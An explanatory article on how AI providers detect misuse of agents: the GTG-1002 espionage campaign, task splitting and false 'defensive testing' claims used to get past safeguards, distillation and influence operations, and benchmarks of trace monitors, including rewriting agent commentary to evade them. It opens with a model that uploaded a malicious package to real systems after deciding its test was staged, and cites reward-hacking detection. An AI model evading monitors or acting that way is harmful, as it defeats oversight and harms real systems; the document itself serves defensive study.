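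Claude Mythos 5 had evidence that it was on the real internet when it uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. It decided that the environment was staged, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. A third model, which Anthropic was testing internally, compromised a real company's application and then noticed that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

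The cloud account was better evidence than the application's appearance, because a realistic application is easy to build for a test, but a link to an unrelated owner is hard to explain. A provider could look for similar evidence by checking who owns an address or web domain, though shared hosting and outdated records would cause some errors.

Knowing for certain that a target is real doesn't establish the user's purpose. In these incidents, the instructions called for an attack, and the intrusions and some of the data were real, but the people running the tests believed that no outside system was within reach. An intruder could write the same instructions and falsely describe a real target as a simulation. Tool results can show that the description is wrong, which is a good reason to stop the run, but they can't show whether the customer knew it was wrong.

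Customers can also change tool results before the model receives them. When tools run on the customer's own computers, the harness returns the output, and a careful intruder could program it to replace a hospital's name with "test-lab-3". The harness would then have to restore the real name whenever it ran a command, but the intruder would have to program this only once. A provider can therefore put more trust in the output of tools that run on its own servers.

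## What speed, volume and repetition reveal

Customers who run tools on their own computers can alter what those tools return, but the provider itself times the requests and measures their length. These measurements can reveal a pattern across requests that each look harmless. The best-known example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in September 2025.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

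The operators built a harness around Claude Code. They entered a target, and an orchestrator divided the attack into small technical jobs for subagents, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking whether a password worked or extracting data. Each job looked legitimate in isolation. The harness kept track of the whole attack, so a subagent could finish its job without any sign of what the result was for. The tools were also weak evidence of intent, because the group relied mostly on standard open-source programs that penetration testers also use.

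The operators also lied about their purpose, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Task splitting left fewer jobs that looked aggressive, and the lie provided an explanation for those that did.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave more details in testimony to Congress in December 2025. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the attackers spread the work over many accounts and used separate instances of the model for parts of the attacks on different targets. Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find one's own vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag. That rule would have flagged these attackers, but also the Brightwell administrator and a great many other defenders.

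Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack, using stolen credentials and deciding what data to take. Anthropic's shorter public summary puts this at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The full report gives two examples of how long each side worked:

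| Stage | Claude's work | Operator's review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the shorter reviews were paired with the shorter runs, the operators were active only 3% to 5% of the time. The 80% to 90% estimate seems to count tasks and effort rather than time. Graham compared the result to a ten-person team with one human manager.

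Long stretches of automated work with brief human approvals are weak evidence of malice. Many developers work this way, and a careful penetration tester would also want to approve an attack on a client's system before it starts. The actions the operators approved are more informative. In the database example, Claude sorted the extracted data by intelligence value, which a hired tester would have little reason to do.

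Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack. Graham testified that Anthropic detected the attack within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The company's automated systems include classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which search for known patterns in text or files. One of these systems prompted a human investigation, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

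Neither account identifies the system that flagged the campaign or what it measured. Anthropic presents the speed of the requests and the balance of data in and out as evidence that the model worked autonomously. These patterns may have helped to detect the campaign, or investigators may have noticed them only afterwards.

Outsiders can't settle this from Anthropic's report. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized Anthropic for describing off-the-shelf techniques and publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could search for. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also notes the missing indicators. The criticism is fair and also applies to the traffic evidence, since the report doesn't give the number of requests per account, the ratio of input to output or any comparison with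 legitimate customers.

### Several operations per second

At the campaign's peak, Anthropic saw thousands of requests and sustained rates of several operations per second. In its public summary, it originally reported the speed as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later. At three per second, 5,000 requests would take nearly half an hour, compared with a few seconds at most at the rate first reported.

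Nobody can read and answer several model responses per second, so requests at that rate must be automated. The rate also suggests that many agents were running at once. Zheng and colleagues recorded a median pace of one request every eight seconds for automatic tool loops. At that pace, it would take about 24 loops to reach three requests per second. This fits Anthropic's description of parallel attacks on several targets, but a company using two dozen agents to update its old software could produce the same rate.

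Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of legitimate sessions and 50% of misuse sessions are agent runs, and the rest are chats. In each group, a fifth of the agent runs exceed one request per second, but no chats do.

| Sessions compared | Legitimate sessions that are fast | Misuse sessions that are fast | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Agent runs only | 20% | 20% | 1 |
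| All sessions, once agents make up half of legitimate use | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The ratio in the first row is 5 only because misusers in this example choose agents more often than legitimate customers do. Once the provider knows that a session is an agent run, its speed adds no evidence about intent. The apparent evidence in the first row also disappears as legitimate customers adopt agents, so a monitor calibrated on older, chat-heavy traffic would become steadily less accurate.

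Speed can still contradict a specific claim. Three requests per second would be hard to reconcile with an account owner's claim to type every message by hand. Speed also affects how quickly a provider has to act. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that reviewed its alerts once a day could easily miss the whole intrusion.

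According to Graham, GTG-1002's human operators kept to the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. This timing, the choice of targets and the network the group used to hide its location helped Anthropic attribute the campaign. Working hours are evidence of where people live, but they are weak evidence of intent, because almost everyone who keeps Chinese office hours is doing ordinary work.

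### Agents and people on websites

Website owners also try to tell agents from people, and they run into similar limits. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognize browsing agents, cites an estimate that AI bots made up 8.7% of web page traffic in 2025. Much of this traffic is benign, such as a chatbot searching the web for its user, but criminals can use the same abilities to try stolen passwords in bulk.

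Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, trained a model on short sequences of mouse events. The order of events and the pauses between them reveal more about who made them than any single event does. Akamai found that agents tend to appear at one point, move straight to another and click, often with gaps of two to three seconds between mouse activity while the agent's model computes the next action. People's movements tend to be messier and richer.

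A pause of a few seconds can therefore be a sign of an agent on a website, while a pause that short before the next message to a model provider usually indicates software. A threshold that worked in one setting would misclassify traffic in the other.

Akamai's false positives were mostly people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. The company considers these genuine edge cases, since a person who moves efficiently looks like an agent, and it expects that adding the average gap and its variation to the model would reduce the errors. A model provider would face a similar case when a developer types one precise instruction and leaves the agent to finish. Mistaking that session for a fully automated one does little harm unless the provider treats automation as suspicious, in which case people come under suspicion for being brief.

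Even a perfect agent detector would not reveal an agent's purpose. Akamai notes that legitimate agents and malicious automation often use the same tools, access patterns and programming interfaces. Akamai's *Agentic AI Is Here — and It’s Shaping the Future of Bot Defense* describes products that look for signs of abuse throughout a visit to a site, whether the visitor is a person or a bot. This approach is closer to what a model provider needs than detecting agents alone.

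### More data in than text out

Anthropic also found a "substantial disparity" between the amount of data going into Claude during the GTG-1002 campaign and the amount of text coming out. Anthropic took this as further evidence that Claude was analyzing stolen information instead of writing explanations for a person to read. In a chat, by contrast, the output is often longer than the input.

The inference is plausible, but raw totals are nearly useless in agent traffic because harnesses keep resending old context. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, the median input was about 370 times the median output, though most of the work on that platform was presumably ordinary. In the developer logs from Zhu and colleagues, the median new input was only about four times the median output. A provider should therefore compare the model's output with the new input alone. Anthropic doesn't specify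 which kind of input it counted or how large the disparity was.

Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens of database records and writes a 4,000-token summary. Counting only new text, the ratio of reading to writing is 500 to 1. That would be highly unusual for a coding session and is good evidence of bulk analysis. But it is poor evidence of theft, because lawyers reviewing documents for a trial, accountants auditing a year of payments and security teams searching their own logs after a break-in would all produce much the same ratio.

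Anthropic's own staff, for example, used Claude extensively to analyze the "enormous amounts of data" that the investigation generated, so their traffic probably had the same imbalance as the attackers'. The evidence that the attackers' data was stolen had to come from elsewhere, such as the credentials they used and the organizations the data belonged to.

The imbalance is more informative when it departs from the account's usual work. The Brightwell audit reads a few lines of scanner output every Saturday. If its harness read 2 million tokens from the customer table one night, that would need an explanation, even though the same volume would be routine for an accounting firm. The explanation might still be innocent, such as a new job the administrator had added to the harness.

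### Repeated formats and instructions

Automated traffic also tends to be repetitive. Several of the influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used fixed templates, so they are a good test of what repetition can show.

Anthropic traced the operation it calls GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that appears to have sold political influence to paying customers. The operation used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Every prompt included instructions for the same JSON structure (a format software can read), along with formatted HTML, exact character limits and three to four internal links per article. Because the output was so regular, software could publish the articles without anyone editing them.

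The format is strong evidence of a publishing pipeline, but a real newspaper or a shop with thousands of product descriptions could use the same format. The differences between the articles were more revealing, because the operation rewrote a single news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. No single article would show this, and an honest newsroom would rarely have a reason to do it.

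The websites also showed signs of coordination. On September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency might do that too, but these sites posed as independent local newsrooms with their own reporters.

One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to run an operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54006. A script requested 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or 100 batches. An odd, fixed combination of requests like this could help a provider recognize the same script on a different account, but by itself it would be weak evidence of deception. The operator gave stronger evidence by naming the script "fake_news_3.py" and writing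 that "no one knows the news is fake."

The Kenyan operation GTG-54004 shows how little a template may reveal about purpose. Its operator requested batches of exactly 50 tweets that praised a government minister or attacked the opposition, and wanted them to look like spontaneous comments from the public. The operator then used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. Within that account, the template has a likelihood ratio of 1 for telling political manipulation from marketing. (Some of the marketing also posed as spontaneous posts, so it wasn't entirely honest either.)

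Repeated text is much better evidence of intent when it states an aim. Anthropic found influence operations that reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In one of them, GTG-84002, which Anthropic links to United Arab Emirates officials, a master file gave Claude the same mission each time, a coordinated operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally."

A provider shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratio of that sentence by itself hundreds of times, because the copies are not independent and one reading of the file is enough to learn the stated aim. The repetition helps rule out some innocent explanations, such as a single experiment or a passage of fiction. Reusing a file is unremarkable, since coding agents routinely load the same project instructions at the start of every session.

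### Agents that run on a schedule

GTG-10007 was an espionage operation that targeted roughly fifty organizations. Its operators were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates. As part of the operation, thirteen collection agents ran as a scheduled job, which continued while the operators were away. The agents downloaded material from publicly accessible sites, including US military and government pages such as contract postings. Another pipeline summarized and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report.

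A regular schedule is very weak evidence of espionage, because much ordinary agent work also runs on a schedule. A company hoping to win defense contracts could easily check the same postings every night. The choice of sources and the style of the summaries narrow the possibilities somewhat, but a think tank might use the same sources and style.

The group's other activity made the purpose of the collection much clearer. The same operators extracted student records from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Without those intrusions, the thirteen agents might have looked like a media-monitoring service.

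The group also used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. These runs contained thousands of calls, often one after another, to a decompiler, a program that turns software back into something like readable code. Such sequences are good evidence of reverse engineering. Legitimate researchers doing this work would probably produce much the same sequences, but this group also attempted to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organizations around the world.

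Volume can also suggest what kind of organization is behind an account. One Chinese operation, GTG-14022, turned 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day into government briefings on dissidents and other perceived threats. Anthropic took the volume as a sign of bureaucratic work rather than occasional use. A public relations firm might well read as many articles a day, so the evidence of surveillance comes from the briefings, not the volume.

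### How near-identical prompts link sessions

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the clearest example of a prompt that is harmless on its own but suspicious when repeated. Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, is a common and legitimate method. But Anthropic found three Chinese AI companies using it covertly on Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

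In one typical prompt, a user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, a request any business might make. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it compares prompts, but a common method is to cut each text into short overlapping runs of words and count the runs that two texts share. A 200-word prompt contains 198 runs of three words. If two such prompts differ only in one word near the middle, such as the name of a target, three runs change and 195 stay the same. Together the prompts contain 201 different runs and share 195 of them, or 97%. Prompts that two people wrote independently for the same job would normally share far fewer.

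The main complication is that many unrelated customers send the same text. Everyone who uses the same harness sends much of the same setup, and people who download the same public framework start with the same prompts. Anthropic's 2026 threat report notes that several attackers used PentAGI, a public penetration-testing framework, or tools derived from it. Honest testers can download it too, so a provider should give unusual text more weight than common text.

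Suppose two sessions by the same operator share a certain passage half the time. If one in 100 unrelated pairs of sessions also shares it, because it comes from a popular framework, the likelihood ratio in favor of a single operator is 50. If only one in a million unrelated pairs shares it, the ratio is 500,000. A ratio of 50 can still leave a single operator unlikely, because nearly all the pairs among a provider's millions of sessions are unrelated.

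Other cues can strengthen a link between accounts. In the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. Measuring each account's speed separately would have been much less useful in a later campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. That campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. One busy developer with a coding agent could exceed that rate. But the campaign added a fixed prompt to each request, which connected the accounts.

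Linking sessions lets a provider use evidence from one to assess the others. Each subagent in the GTG-1002 campaign received a job that looked legitimate, but a provider that could connect a password check in one session to a data extraction in another would have had much better evidence of an intrusion. Providers can make such connections only if they keep enough of each session to compare. A link alone is not evidence of misuse, because large companies also send the same prompt from many accounts.

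Links can also reveal one method used against many unrelated victims. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operator, found an attack that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. A security firm might run the same test for thirty clients, although probably over a longer period, and unlike GTG-50020 it should be able to show a contract with each of them.

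## Tests of monitors that read agent traces

Providers handle far too many agent runs for people to read, so monitors read them first. In published tests, the better monitors separate harmful runs from harmless ones very well. Those results are hard to apply to real agent traffic because many of the test traces are full of user instructions, and because misuse is far more common in the tests than it is likely to be among a provider's customers.

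### Splitting a task into harmless parts

A user has split a harmful task if they make a series of requests that together achieve the harmful goal, but no single request does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses this definition in a benchmark from the University of Oxford.

In one of its traces, the user asks an agent to look up a company's employee portal, draft an email from the IT department, open an email account, send the email to staff and save the replies. The agent then has to log in to the portal and send a summary of the company's finances to an outside address. Looking up a portal or opening an email account is unremarkable by itself, but by the end the agent has phished employees' passwords and stolen financial data.

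An attacker can also mix in unrelated, harmless requests, as half of the benchmark's harmful split-task traces do. An orchestrator can give each part of the task to a different subagent, and a monitor that reads one subagent's trace at a time then has no advantage over one that reads a single message. Pramod and colleagues consider the orchestrator's own trace the natural place to monitor, because it contains every part. A provider has that trace only if its own model is the orchestrator. If an ordinary program does the orchestrating instead, the provider has to link the separate sessions.

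### How a monitor turns a trace into a flag

Monitors differ in what they read and when they score it. Some read only the latest message, some read the whole history, some skip the agent's replies, and some read only its tool calls. A monitor that scores every message can stop a run before the next tool call, while one that scores finished sessions can only support an audit.

The provider then picks a threshold and flags every trace that scores at or above it. Suppose three harmful traces score 9, 7 and 4 out of 10, and three benign ones score 6, 3 and 2. A threshold of 7 catches two harmful traces and flags no benign ones. Lowering it to 4 catches all three harmful traces but also flags the benign one that scored 6, so the false-positive rate rises from zero to one third.

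In practice, the provider scores a set of benign traces and picks a threshold that only, say, 5% of them reach. This is impossible if the monitor gives 12% of benign traces its highest possible score, because any threshold that flags anything then has a false-positive rate of at least 12%.

A monitor that scores every step is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a long run. If each step of an honest run has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a run of 50 steps has a 4.9% chance of at least one, and a run of 500 steps has a 39% chance. Because one false flag can interrupt a legitimate session, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set their final thresholds by the share of benign traces flagged.

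Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance with its AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the share of misuse caught against the false-positive rate. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. In the example above, the harmful trace scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1.

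### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues assembled about 6,200 traces. For the split tasks, they took lists of user requests from an earlier dataset and had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, write the agent's replies, tool calls and the tools' results. This produced 1,164 harmful traces and 583 benign ones with a similar structure.

A second group of 2,828 traces tests prompt injection, in which a tool result contains an instruction from an attacker. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 of them and ignores it in the other 947, which count as benign. The remaining 1,644 traces are copies of harmful traces, but they end early, when the agent refuses to continue.

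The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The last two columns cover split tasks only, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads and rates | AUC, split tasks | AUC, injected instructions | Harmful traces caught | First flag came in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message; rates the action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 78% | 33% |
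| Whole history; rates the purpose of the tasks | 0.96 | 0.52 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole history; rates the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another call picked from the history; rates how suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 0.99 | 93% | 50% |

The second and third monitors use the same model and can read the same history, so most of the difference in their results on injected instructions must come from the question each is asked. Every injection trace contains the attacker's instruction, even when the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the agent's action can distinguish obeying the instruction from ignoring it, but one that judges the content of the conversation reacts to the instruction in both cases. The content monitor tested here gave its highest score to 63% of the benign injection traces.

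This is a strong result for stopping harmful actions, but it is less useful for inferring a customer's intent, because the user in an injection trace is the victim.

Monitors flagged many traces in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Those that rated the agent's action flagged 28% to 48% of these traces with most models, and the monitor that rated the purpose of the tasks nearly always flagged more than 80%. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. But the user did ask for something harmful, so a provider interested in the user's purpose might well want the flag. A monitor can be good at detecting whether the agent is doing harm but poor at detecting whether the user means harm, or the reverse.

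The split tasks also seem easier to detect than the definition suggests. A monitor that reads only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90, but it should have done little better than chance if no single step looked harmful. In 60% of the traces where the labeling model found a harmful step, the agent took one before it reached the final goal. The subagent jobs in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 each looked legitimate in isolation, so they would probably have been harder for a monitor to detect.

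### Flags that come too early

AUC gives full credit for a flag anywhere in a trace, even after the stolen data has been sent out. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first commitment to a harmful step and the action that completes the harm. In the phishing example, the agent drafts the email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails out the financial data at message 68, so the first flag is timely if it comes anywhere from message 25 to message 68.

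On injected instructions, the monitor that rated the latest action flagged 95% of the harmful traces in time, even though the window was usually only two messages long. On split tasks, no monitor in the main test flagged much more than half of the harmful traces in time. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold on the same traces they used to measure the result. When they set the thresholds on separate benign traces, the share flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

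Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early. The researchers examined 21 of them. Eighteen concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or profiling a private person from public pages. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late, and one had no good reason.

I would not count the early flags as simple failures, because a draft phishing email is useful evidence for a reviewer even if nobody has sent it. But it is a weak reason to end a run automatically, because companies write such emails to train their own staff.

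### The user's words are still in the traces

The benchmark doesn't measure how well monitors work when no person is writing to the agent. Each split task is a series of user messages, usually about seven, and the agent handles each one before the next arrives. Monitors that read only the user messages and tool results, without the agent's replies, reached an AUC of up to 0.96. In an automated pipeline, they might have one templated instruction followed by forty tool results.

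Removing the user's messages wouldn't remove all of their content, because the agent in these traces usually says what it is about to do before it calls a tool, and often repeats the request when it does. This helps explain why a monitor can do well with the agent's current message alone, though many harnesses don't produce such commentary.

The tool results are simulated too. The model that wrote them for the split tasks had been told the user's goal, so it could have left hints that a real port scanner would not. The researchers rewrote 50 harmful traces without telling the model the goal, and the AUC on the opening messages barely changed (0.881, compared with 0.885). This makes an obvious leak unlikely, but the simulated results could still differ from real tool output in other ways.

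In a small check on 50 harmful traces, Pramod and colleagues masked the user's stated intent, and the share the monitor caught rose from 70% to 72%. When they masked the agent's commentary as well, it rose to 84%. These gains may not mean that the monitor got better at telling harmful traces from benign ones, because the researchers set the flagging threshold on unmasked benign traces and give no false-positive rate for masked ones. A monitor that gives higher suspicion scores when text is missing would catch more misuse in this test, but it would also flag more benign traces that had been masked.

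In another check, Gemma 4 rewrote all of the agent's commentary to make it look innocent, with up to five attempts and feedback on why the previous one failed. The tool calls and the user's requests stayed the same. At most 2 of 40 split-task traces escaped the monitor. The tool calls and requests together were evidently enough for detection, but the test can't separate their effects.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) tested a detector for agents that cheat on their assigned tasks, for example by tampering with the tests that grade them. With the full trace, the detector had an AUC of 0.95 and caught 83% of the cheating at a 5% false-positive rate. When all text except tool calls and terminal output was removed, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share caught fell to 9%.

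The text that mattered there was mainly the agent's reasoning, not a user's words. The loss also depends on the detector. An earlier monitor that the study uses for comparison still had an AUC of 0.92 on traces stripped in this way, but it caught only 44% of the cheating at the 5% false-positive rate.

No one appears to have published a test that removes the human text from traces of real agent misuse and of legitimate use, then measures how much worse monitors perform on each. The traces from the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned would suit such a test well if paired with traces from legitimate security customers.

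### Detectors that read only tool calls

Some detectors never had the user's words in the first place. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested several on sessions that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Zavrak turned each session into a graph, with tool calls as points and links for their order and for data that passed from one to another. The detectors then used different amounts of this information:

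| What the detector used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Tool names, a numeric code for the arguments and the length of each result, with the graph | 0.64 |
| Text of the arguments and results, with the graph | 0.92 |
| The same text, with a simple neural network and no graph | 0.90 |
| The same text, with decision trees and no graph | 0.975 |

The text of the calls mattered far more than the structure of the session. A provider that could record only which tools ran and how much they returned would get results close to those in the first row.

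These attacks don't closely resemble misuse by a customer. An attacker had tampered with a tool's input, output, or both, which changed the text, whereas someone who uses a standard scanner for a bad purpose leaves normal text behind. The closest equivalent in the data is an attack that changes only an input, such as a file path, because scanning a stranger's server instead of one's own also changes one input. The graph-based detector caught 37% of these input-only attacks in a sample of 57.

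The results also depend on how the researcher divides the data. When sessions with the same task appeared in both the training and the test data, the AUC in the first row rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because the detector could memorize which tools went with which task. The attacked sessions all came from one language model and the benign ones from eight, so detectors that read the text may have learned that model's style.

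Detectors can fail completely on traces from a source they weren't trained on. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on one benchmark of injected instructions and tested them on another. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. One of them reached an AUC of 0.996 when it was trained and tested on the second benchmark alone.

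AlignmentCheck, a published monitor trained on neither benchmark, reached 0.93 on the second one. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action serves some aim other than the user's. Access to the user's request may explain this score, but AlignmentCheck was also the only detector in the comparison that relied on a large language model's judgment. The method can't catch a dishonest user, because an agent that steals data from a database on its user's instructions is doing what the user asked.

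### Measuring the whole session

Banks detect fraud from patterns across many transactions. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its detector reduces a session to 42 numbers and takes about five milliseconds per check. Eleven of the numbers describe the prompt, including its length and any suspicious keywords. Another eleven are modeled on fraud signals, such as bursts of risky actions, a new recipient and the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something out. The rest cover retries, tool choice and outside content.

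The researchers generated 12,000 sessions from templates. In the main test, the detector had an AUC of 0.97, caught 66% of the harmful examples and was right in 90% of its flags. They also removed groups of features and trained it again:

| Features | AUC | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 0.96 | 94% |
| All except the prompt features | 0.92 | 87% |
| All except the fraud-style features | 0.92 | 76% |
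| Prompt features alone | 0.81 | 62% |
| Fraud-style features alone | 0.91 | 87% |

This is the most direct published measure of how much worse a detector performs without the prompt, and the difference is modest. The prompt features the researchers removed were mostly counts and keyword matches, and none included a stated purpose, so the result doesn't show that a provider can do without the user's words.

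The fraud-style features also had an advantage they might not have in real traffic. In one of the four attack templates, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails an outside recipient, and one feature measures almost exactly that. The study labels a session harmful if such a sequence occurs, so a bookkeeper who sends the payroll file to an outside accountant every month would fit the pattern. The study shows that a fast detector can find known sequences, which is useful, but it does not consider the purpose behind them.

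### Even good monitors raise mostly false alarms

Half of the sessions in that test were attacks. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of similar detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. Misuse is surely much rarer in a provider's traffic, so a far smaller share of flags would be correct there.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider handles 10 million sessions, that 1 in 10,000 is misuse, and that the monitor catches 90% of it. The monitor then correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 cases of misuse. The number of false flags depends on the false-positive rate:

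| False-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999,900 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 47% |

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 in the first row (90% divided by 10%) and 9,000 in the last. Yu and colleagues' detector was right in 90% of its flags. If half of its test examples were harmful, its ratio would also be about 9, and it would be right in about 0.09% of its flags in this invented traffic.

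AUC doesn't depend on how common misuse is, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. Abbasi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.88 for one of their detectors, but it raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks. Between 4% and 12% of the alerts were correct, depending on how many innocent sessions resembled attacks. A provider with many penetration testers among its customers should expect results near the bottom of such a range.

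The 10% false-positive rate in the Oxford test is therefore far too high for automatic blocking. With Gemma 4, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type had no usable threshold at a 2% false-positive rate, because too many benign traces received the highest scores.

The monitor that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI comes closer to what a provider needs. It reads the language model's internal activity as the model processes each token, which only the model's operator can do. The researchers divided traces into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign traces, the monitor caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of the benign test traces. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text of the traces, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks with its threshold set for the same 5% target.

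At the same threshold, the monitor flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from SWE-chat and 5.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, about ten times the rate. The comparison is rough because the questions were single prompts, but it suggests that false alarms would mainly affect security professionals. If the monitor caught 90% of misuse sessions in the invented traffic above, about 1.6% of its flags would be correct at the lower false-alarm rate and 0.16% at the higher one.

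The monitor also caught harmful requests more often than harmful help from the model. That is a worrying sign for pipelines, where a monitor may have little to judge by besides the model's own actions. In a replay of successful attacks by an automated red-teaming agent, the monitor cut the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.3% to 0.56%. Still, it missed at least one route to 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors, and the attacker had not known about the monitor or tried to evade it.

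Tests of this size can't confirm the very low false-positive rates a provider needs. Some of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of 0.12%. Showing with similar confidence that a rate is below 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 benign sessions with no false flags. The Oxford researchers measured false positives on split tasks with 525 benign traces, so one false flag would give a rate of 0.19%.

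A provider can use a noisy monitor if a flag leads to a second check instead of a ban. Suppose the monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, and the slower second check wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent sessions it receives. The combined false-positive rate is then 0.01%. If each stage catches 95% of the misuse that reaches it, the two together catch about 90%, which gives the last row of the table.

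Two-stage monitoring works only if the two stages make different mistakes. *DriftNet* (2026) tests another detector of hijacked agents and examines the detector's fourteen false alarms. Some came from routine security patches, clean-up commands and log inspection, which resembled what an intruder does after breaking in. The detector gave twelve of the fourteen a probability above 99%, so a slightly higher threshold would not have removed them. A second monitor that read the same trace could easily make the same mistake. The second check is likely to help more if it uses evidence from outside the trace, such as who holds the account and whether the system's owner has agreed to the work.

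## Account identity and verified authorization

If a monitor flags the Brightwell audit, a reviewer needs to know who holds the account, whether that person is allowed to do security testing, and whether the owner of 10.20.4.17 has agreed to this test. The trace contains almost none of this information. Providers have therefore begun to collect evidence before the work starts, by checking identities, asking how applicants will use the model, and approving particular projects. Because this evidence is tied to the account, not the text, reviewers can use it for an unattended agent run just as they can for a chat.

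### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot intended to make the company's safeguards obstruct honest dual-use work less often while still preventing misuse. The programme now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as analyzing malware. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and gives access to models OpenAI built for cybersecurity.

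Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI describes these steps:

1. Sign in to an account on an eligible paid plan and open the setup checklist.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure sign-in methods and disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message. At least one method must be a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy to another device.
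3. Save the recovery keys and sign in again.
4. Verify identity. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, this includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona, an identity-verification company, runs the check.
5. Choose which physical key to use for Daybreak.
6. Wait for a decision, which also depends on the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could contribute to security more widely.

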